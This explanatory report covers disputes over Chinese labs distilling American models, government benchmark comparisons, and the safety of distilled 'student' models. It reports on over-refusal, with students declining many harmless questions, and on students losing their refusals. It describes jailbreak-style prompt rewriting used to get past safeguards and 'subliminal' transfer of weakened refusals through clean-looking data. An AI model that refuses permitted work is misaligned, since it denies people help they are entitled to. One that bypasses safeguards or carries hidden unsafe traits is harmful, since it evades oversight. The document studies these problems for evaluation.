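OpenAI has made similar complaints. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

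*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China denied the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently. Researchers interviewed for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) said there was no evidence for it. At a meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

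American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful because Kimi K2.5 is an open model. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that other prominent US developers build products directly on Chinese models.

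### How much the rivals' answers contribute

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. If these claims are right, Chinese models should fall behind once their developers lose access to American ones.

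The main evidence for this view is how much text the developers allegedly collected and how quickly they sought output from new models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained about 20 billion tokens. Lambert accepts that the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model.

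Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much computing power such benefits save. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, combined. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. As one piece of evidence, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation alone presumably saved less.

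The opposing view is that a rival's answers now help a model mainly at the start of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* showed that a model can learn to reason by reinforcement learning without first copying worked examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues from this that copied answers make the early stages cheaper but aren't essential. In the later stages, the model learns from its own attempts, and the hard problems are building varied tasks and checking the results reliably. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write examples instead, as American companies pay American experts.

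Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback, which would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best recent example for this side. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored far higher on many benchmarks, and Z.ai attributes the gain entirely to additional post-training on more tasks with more computing power. Lambert finds this convincing in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), because a company can't simply copy the software and training tasks that reinforcement learning needs. However, the explanation is Z.ai's own, and the shared base model doesn't rule out new data from a rival during post-training.

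Anthropic and Lambert also disagree about whether a rival's model can help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which would provide rewards for training, and that developers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of training tasks. Lambert replies that the numbers were very small, that model graders are unreliable, and that using the strongest models this way would cost too much.

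Whether DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were negligible, as Lambert considers them, depends on their length and content. At 25,000 tokens each, they would contain 3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that Epoch AI says can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. They would be far less useful if many contained only grades. Lambert's objection about dates is stronger, because Fable 5 probably came too late to influence Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. That would undermine Kratsios's specific allegation but not the claim that Moonshot used earlier Claude models.

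Neither side has compared two versions of a leading Chinese model, one trained on answers from American models and one trained without them. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of quickly expanding chip production in China. That forecast is about computing power, so it doesn't show how Chinese developers would manage without Claude's answers. It is consistent with a view the two sides largely share, since Anthropic also says that Chinese developers have world-class talent and are limited by a shortage of computing power.

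### Developers' scores and government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since 2025. The agency has since become CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its first evaluation covered three DeepSeek models. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. A few months later, CAISI (2025) added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking:

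| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 15 to 34 points below GPT-5 on the cybersecurity tests, but someone who saw only the last two rows of the table would have thought the two models were equal.

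CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most useful comparison of a developer's claims with independent results. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
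| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, unpublished set) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall rating comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who have taken an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

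pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

with σ the logistic function, as in Chatbot Arena's ranking. On the published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about three times as high, and GPT-5.5's were about 14 times as high.

DeepSeek's claim can mislead even if its figures are accurate. CAISI reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond result, and in CAISI's own tests DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and better on OTIS-AIME. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly because they counted different tests. In programming, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public benchmark and 16 points behind on the unpublished one.

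That pattern is not enough to show that a model copied a rival, because GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same one. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled from the company's own larger models, so the pattern may be typical of distilled models, and it can't be used to identify the teacher. It could also come from a focus on well-known benchmarks, or PortBench may just be better at separating strong models.

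Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 had the same problem. The company placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 87.1% and 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

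Moonshot and the British and American institutes tested largely different things in Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and that the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. The institutes tested only its ability to attack computer systems. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

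The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap in cyberattack ability. This is possible because a developer who copies coding sessions may not get examples of the hardest attacks. But a company that put little effort into training its model for cyberattacks would get the same result without copying anyone. Broader measures show a modest gap. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163. The gap between the leading American and Chinese models was about 3 points in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025.

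### Weaknesses of the government tests

CAISI is independent of the Chinese developers, but it is part of the US government, which is a party to the dispute. When the agency published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI's detailed results are more balanced. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and it chose its tests before seeing the results.

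The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI combined the tests. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, so it counted as much as all three mathematics contests together. It was also one of the model's weakest results, so different weights could have made the lag shorter. The method also assigns each model a single ability level, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 in some subjects and far behind in others.

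CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, software and limits on how much text a model may process. Outsiders can't check PortBench because its tasks are secret, though secrecy also prevents developers from training on them. The Kimi K3 assessment estimated the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks and described the results as preliminary.

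A lag between public releases may also understate how far ahead the American companies are. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, the American companies would have stronger unreleased models that outside tests don't include.

The White House argued in an April memorandum that models distilled without permission only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). CAISI's results for DeepSeek and Z.ai partly support this, although they don't establish that either company's model was distilled. Lebovic considers the generalisation out of date and cites the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

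### Why resemblance is weak proof of copying

Researchers have tried to detect distillation from a model's answers alone. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*, proposed two measures. For the first, an LLM judge rated how closely a model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o's August 2024 version in style, logic and detail, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar):

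| Model | General prompts (Arena-Hard) | Mathematics (Numina) | Average, including ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.09 | 4.31 | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max | 3.89 | 4.34 | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.93 | 4.13 | 4.10 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 3.79 | 4.40 | 4.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.63 |

Lee and colleagues interpret high similarity scores as a sign of more distillation. But in mathematics, Qwen-Max and Phi-4 resembled GPT-4o more than an earlier version of GPT-4o did. Correct solutions to the same problem tend to look alike, so a model can raise its score by answering correctly. Developers who hire similar experts or train on the same websites could also end up with similar models.

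For the second measure, the researchers used a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get past a model's safeguards, then counted how often the model said it was GPT or Claude. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did so most often. Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as focused on distilling GPT, did not have the highest score, perhaps because Microsoft had trained it to give the right name. The test can therefore miss a model that learned heavily from a rival.

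Testing whether a model misstates its identity can also flag models that had no teacher. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong identity in 20.8% of attempts, and the fine-tuned version in 0.1%. If deliberate copying during fine-tuning were the main cause, one would expect the fine-tuned version to have the higher rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that base models may pick up false identity claims from chatbot text on the internet.

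A July 2026 experiment supports this explanation. Before any fine-tuning, OLMo-3-32B, an openly documented base model, identified itself as GPT in 25.6% of its answers to questions about its identity. Its pre-training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. The rate rose to 45.5% after the model was fine-tuned on 1,000 answers written by people rather than chatbots.

Training on a teacher's answers has an additional effect. With GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts, the figure rose to 70.5%. The model claimed to be Claude 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on the human answers. The researchers had removed every mention of models and companies from the data, so OLMo probably associated Claude's way of writing with the name Claude. Answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little effect. Each figure comes from one training run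 and 22 questions, each asked eight times.

A follow-up experiment separated writing style from identity by having one model answer in the style of another, such as Gemini in the style of Claude. Students trained on these answers wrote more like the imitated model but were hardly more likely to say they were that model. Their claims about their identity leaned towards the model that had written the answers. A model's false claim about its identity may therefore give some information about its teacher, but it doesn't prove copying, because such claims can easily arise by accident and are easy to train away. Kimi K3 sometimes calls itself Claude when asked in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes calls itself DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

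Even genuine traces of Claude in a model might have got there indirectly. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, Thinking Machines could have passed some of Claude's habits on to Inkling while lawfully using Kimi's answers. Account records like those Anthropic describes are better evidence because they can link particular requests to particular people. They can show that a company collected a rival's answers, but not that it trained its released model on them or how much the model improved as a result.

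## Safety claims about imitation models

A student that copies its teacher's answers also copies how the teacher declines requests. It apologises, explains that it can't help with something illegal and offers a harmless alternative, often in nearly the same words. The student can learn this pattern without learning to tell which requests call for it, so a developer who takes the refusals as a sign that it is about as safe as the teacher could be mistaken.

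### Less toxic text in the Berkeley experiment

Gudibande and colleagues tested their students on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that can draw abusive language from a model. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a program that estimates how toxic a text is. The students' text was significantly less toxic than that of their base models, and its toxicity fell further as the team added imitation data. The team attributed this to the students learning to abstain much as ChatGPT does.

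This is a real benefit because, when the harm lies in the wording, a student that copies better wording does less harm, whatever else it has failed to learn. OpenAI had carefully trained ChatGPT to avoid such output, and the students picked up some of that behavior without anyone writing safety data for them.

However, the result is weak evidence of how the students would handle unfamiliar requests. Perspective API rates the language of a text and doesn't measure whether a reader could use it to do harm. A courteous, well-organised guide to fraud would score well, and so would a refusal to answer a harmless question. The students may have learned to abstain when a prompt contains slurs or violent words, which wouldn't stop them from answering a harmful request in mild language.

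In later students, the two kinds of safety diverged widely. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four students of DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models. On RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity was 17.7% for the chat models and 20.3% for the students. On a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 80% for the chat models and 20% for the students. An evaluator who ran only RealToxicityPrompts would have concluded that little was wrong.

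The students also declined 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. They declined only 8% of questions about events after their training, which they should have refused to answer, while the chat models declined 25%. The students did better than the chat models on privacy. When given examples of proper refusals, they revealed personal details in 5% of cases instead of 22%.

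### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless in a late stage of reinforcement learning. Its students had only supervised fine-tuning, so they missed that stage. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, gave all seven models 310 openly harmful requests and 250 disguised ones, which language models had written to get past safeguards. A judge model called Llama Guard classified the responses, including the reasoning:

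| Model | Safe responses to open requests | Safe responses to disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Student, Llama 8B | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Student, Llama 70B | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 84.7% | 62.8% |

Even the best student scored 29 points below its teacher on open requests, but the teacher was not clearly ahead of the larger students on disguised ones. The smallest student did much better on disguised requests than on open ones, but this is unlikely to reflect good judgement. It may have failed to produce anything harmful because the prompts were complicated.

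The scores were also lower because the team counted unsafe reasoning against a model even when its final answer was safe. This combination occurred in 22% of the R1 models' responses to harmful requests from the first set.

These figures don't show that imitation removed any safety. According to Jiang and colleagues' list of models, DeepSeek built five of the six students from base models that hadn't had the usual training as assistants, so those students may never have learned to refuse reliably. The sixth, with 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

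Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested that student alongside both its starting model and its teacher, with GPT-4o as the main judge. The table gives the share of safe responses:

| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | Student | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of laws and company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
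| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests, so training on R1's answers probably weakened existing safeguards in this case. The student was also less safe than R1 on two of the tests. Predicting the student's safety from R1's results would have overestimated it for the code tool and underestimated it for cyberattacks.

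Results in Chinese are more mixed. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), researchers at China Unicom compared the six students with chat models from the same families. On average, the students refused slightly fewer risky questions than the chat models (59.4% against 60.7%) but also gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% against 5.6%). The researchers conclude that distillation generally reduced safety, but the rate of harmful answers rose only in the two pairs whose chat model had given none, to 1.3% and 0.9%. Most of these chat models were not the students' starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation.

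The same researchers then fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 safety and step-by-step reasoning examples. Refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful answers fell to 1.6%, with little loss of reasoning ability. Direct safety training can therefore repair some of the damage, but it can also make a model refuse too broadly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two safety-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. They more often refused requests whose harmful aim they had to infer, though still not reliably. They also refused 36% and 41% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%.

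### Copying refusals directly

A developer might expect better results from training a student on nothing but a safe teacher's responses to harmful prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini. They collected its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three small chat models on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages absent from the training data:

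| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |

Models trained to imitate a safe teacher became less safe, although the change for Llama could be due to chance. GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 300 answers and found a discrepancy of 4.6%, far too small to explain the result for Gemma.

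The training answers may explain the decline in safety. A judge model classified 57% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, in which the teacher discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A student can more easily learn to discuss such subjects than to avoid giving harmful help. When the researchers removed the boundary cases, the decline in safety shrank or reversed. The students' scores in school mathematics had also fallen by 5 to 8 points, so the training may have done some general damage.

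Training a model on another model's safe answers sometimes makes it safer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a safety gain of 25.3% for an R1 student trained on data from Qwen3-8B. But training on another model's answers consistently weakened reasoning in these experiments.

Training on harmless data can weaken refusals too. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, partly to predict the reference answers and partly to match a larger model's token probabilities. On HarmBench, where a judge model scores responses to harmful requests, the rate of harmful compliance rose from 12% to 40% for Llama, from 18% to 31% for Qwen and from 12% to 20% for Gemma.

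The teacher was only part of the cause. Fine-tuning on the same instructions without a teacher raised Qwen's rate to 32%, slightly more than distillation did, and Llama's to 23%. When the researchers trained without the markers that normally structure a chat, distillation did less damage to all three students. The measured change also depended on the test. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama's rate rose only from 3% to 5%, so a developer who used that test alone would have missed most of the change.

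### What a refusal rate leaves open

Some evaluators detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because this method measures wording, a student model that copies wording can easily pass it. Jiang and colleagues compared several methods with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Searching for refusal phrases matched the human labels 70% of the time, and Llama Guard matched them 88%.

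A judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it can't tell whether the model has become less willing to help with harm or has merely learned one sentence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) separates these possibilities by measuring how training changed the probability of many different refusals. For a harmful request x and a refusal r, the change is

Δ(r) = log p_after(r | x) − log p_before(r | x)

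If Δ rises for the refusal the model uses most often but falls for refusals in other words, the model has learned a phrase. If Δ rises for all of them, the model has become more likely to refuse in general. One Qwen model in the study used the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that," for all its flat refusals of harmless test prompts. The method requires access to token probabilities, but the model doesn't have to generate anything, so chance differences between sampled answers can't affect the result.

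Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning traces may have a related weakness. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether an 8-billion-parameter student of R1 refused a request depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The study suggests that such students may learn what deliberation looks like without fully learning to use it to make decisions. This remains a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways.

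### Traits that the training text does not show

A developer might hope to rule out unsafe behaviour by reading the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can take on a teacher's trait from data with no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example.
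2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal.

The student may name cats more often than before. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with wolves, one Qwen model's rate rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

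The effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). One proposed explanation is that a model can't make some tokens more likely without also changing the probability of unrelated ones. Two copies of a model share these accidental connections, while a model with a different training history has different ones. When teacher and student are copies of the same model, learning the teacher's slightly unusual numbers can therefore also shift the student's preferences.

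König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found a similar effect on refusals. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse, had it answer harmless prompts and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged the responses to 100 harmful requests. The researchers calculated how much of the teacher's change had reached the student:

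τ = (altered teacher's student − control student) / (altered teacher − original teacher)

The most altered Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers 92% of the time, up from 4%. Its student did so 60% of the time, compared with 6% for the control student, so τ, the student's increase over the control divided by the teacher's increase, was 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama 2, τ was 0.32 at the same setting and close to zero when the teacher's refusals were only moderately weakened.

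This demonstration is less clean than the one with numbers, because a teacher that seldom refuses may also add fewer warnings to its harmless answers, and the student could have learned from that visible difference. But someone who checked the data only for harmful content would have found no reason for concern.

Nief and colleagues also found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small added set (a method called LoRA), and that it usually weakened or disappeared when the opening instructions in testing differed from those in training. König and colleagues used a form of LoRA too, so their result might not hold if all parameters were trained. The risk is probably greatest for a developer who trains one version of a model on another version's outputs, and smaller for one who trains a Qwen model on Claude's answers.

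Where subliminal learning occurs, testing the student only for the teacher's known trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can shift more strongly towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. A developer therefore has to test the student's behaviour broadly, even after finding nothing suspicious in the training text.

### Two opposite errors in tests for dangerous capability

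Some safety claims concern what a model could help someone do, for example in biology or cyberattacks, rather than how often it refuses. Many tests pose dangerous tasks and have a grader decide whether the answers would help. The score then depends on two quantities:

score = (1 − share of tasks refused) × share of the remaining answers that convince the grader

Neither is the same as the share of tasks on which the model's help would actually work. Two invented students illustrate the problem:

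| | Tasks refused | Other answers that convince the grader | Score | Tasks on which its best attempt would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 10% | 80% | 72% | 10% |
| Student B | 90% | 80% | 8% | 50% |

Student A appears nine times as dangerous as student B because it has learned to write fluent, technical answers, though they are mostly wrong. Student B could help with five times as many tasks as student A, but it has also copied its teacher's refusals.

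Student A's kind of error is likely when the grader judges how helpful an answer looks. Zhou and colleagues measured how harmful unsafe answers were with reward models, which predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Reasoning models scored higher than comparable models without reasoning, and the researchers concluded that stronger reasoning makes unsafe answers more harmful. That may be true, but a detailed and orderly answer could score well even if its instructions would fail. In their phishing test, one language model played the victim and another graded the attacker's social skills. The R1 student averaged 1.96 out of 5 and its starting model averaged 1.61, but this difference doesn't establish that the student would deceive more people.

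Student B's kind of error matters most for models that anyone can download and train further. Budathoki and colleagues' student models lost some of their refusals when trained on harmless instructions, so a downloadable model's refusals are a poor guide to what it could do later. An evaluator can estimate the underlying ability by testing the model on harmless tasks that require the same skills, or by testing a version from before the developer added refusals.

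Measuring outcomes is the most direct protection against convincing but useless answers, because a fluent but faulty protocol earns no credit when the experiment fails. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They registered their analysis plan in advance and used independent adjudicators. Although leading models had already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

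The trial had 153 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from using the models, and later models may be more useful. It also didn't test imitation models in particular. Like student B's score, an outcome trial can underestimate a model's ability if the model refuses questions it could have answered. These trials are also too slow and expensive to repeat for every new student.

### What a safety claim about a student should rest on

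A safety claim should rest on tests of the version of the student that people will use. The teacher's evaluation can't replace these tests, because the student has different knowledge and has usually missed some of the teacher's training. A student that calls itself Claude may lack Claude's safeguards. Even when Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma only on a safe teacher's responses to harmful prompts, it gave unsafe answers about seven times as often as the teacher. A high win rate can't replace safety tests either, because LLM judges' overall verdicts follow style more closely than safety.

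The developer should give the same tests to the student, its starting model and its teacher. The tests should include some harmful requests unlike those in the training data, such as requests in other languages or requests whose aim the model has to infer. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. If a judge model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its verdicts.

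Safety tests also need to try each request several times, because users can ask again. On 60 harmful requests, Jiang and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter student responded safely in 60% of single attempts, but it responded safely in all five attempts for only 33% of the requests. R1 responded safely in 94% of single attempts, and in all five attempts for 78% of the requests.

If a student gives no unsafe answers to n independent requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). After 100 requests with no unsafe answers, a developer can claim only that the rate is probably below 3%, and only for requests like those in the test. A claim about dangerous capability needs separate evidence from tests that don't treat refusals as inability. Any further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, is a reason to rerun the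 tests.
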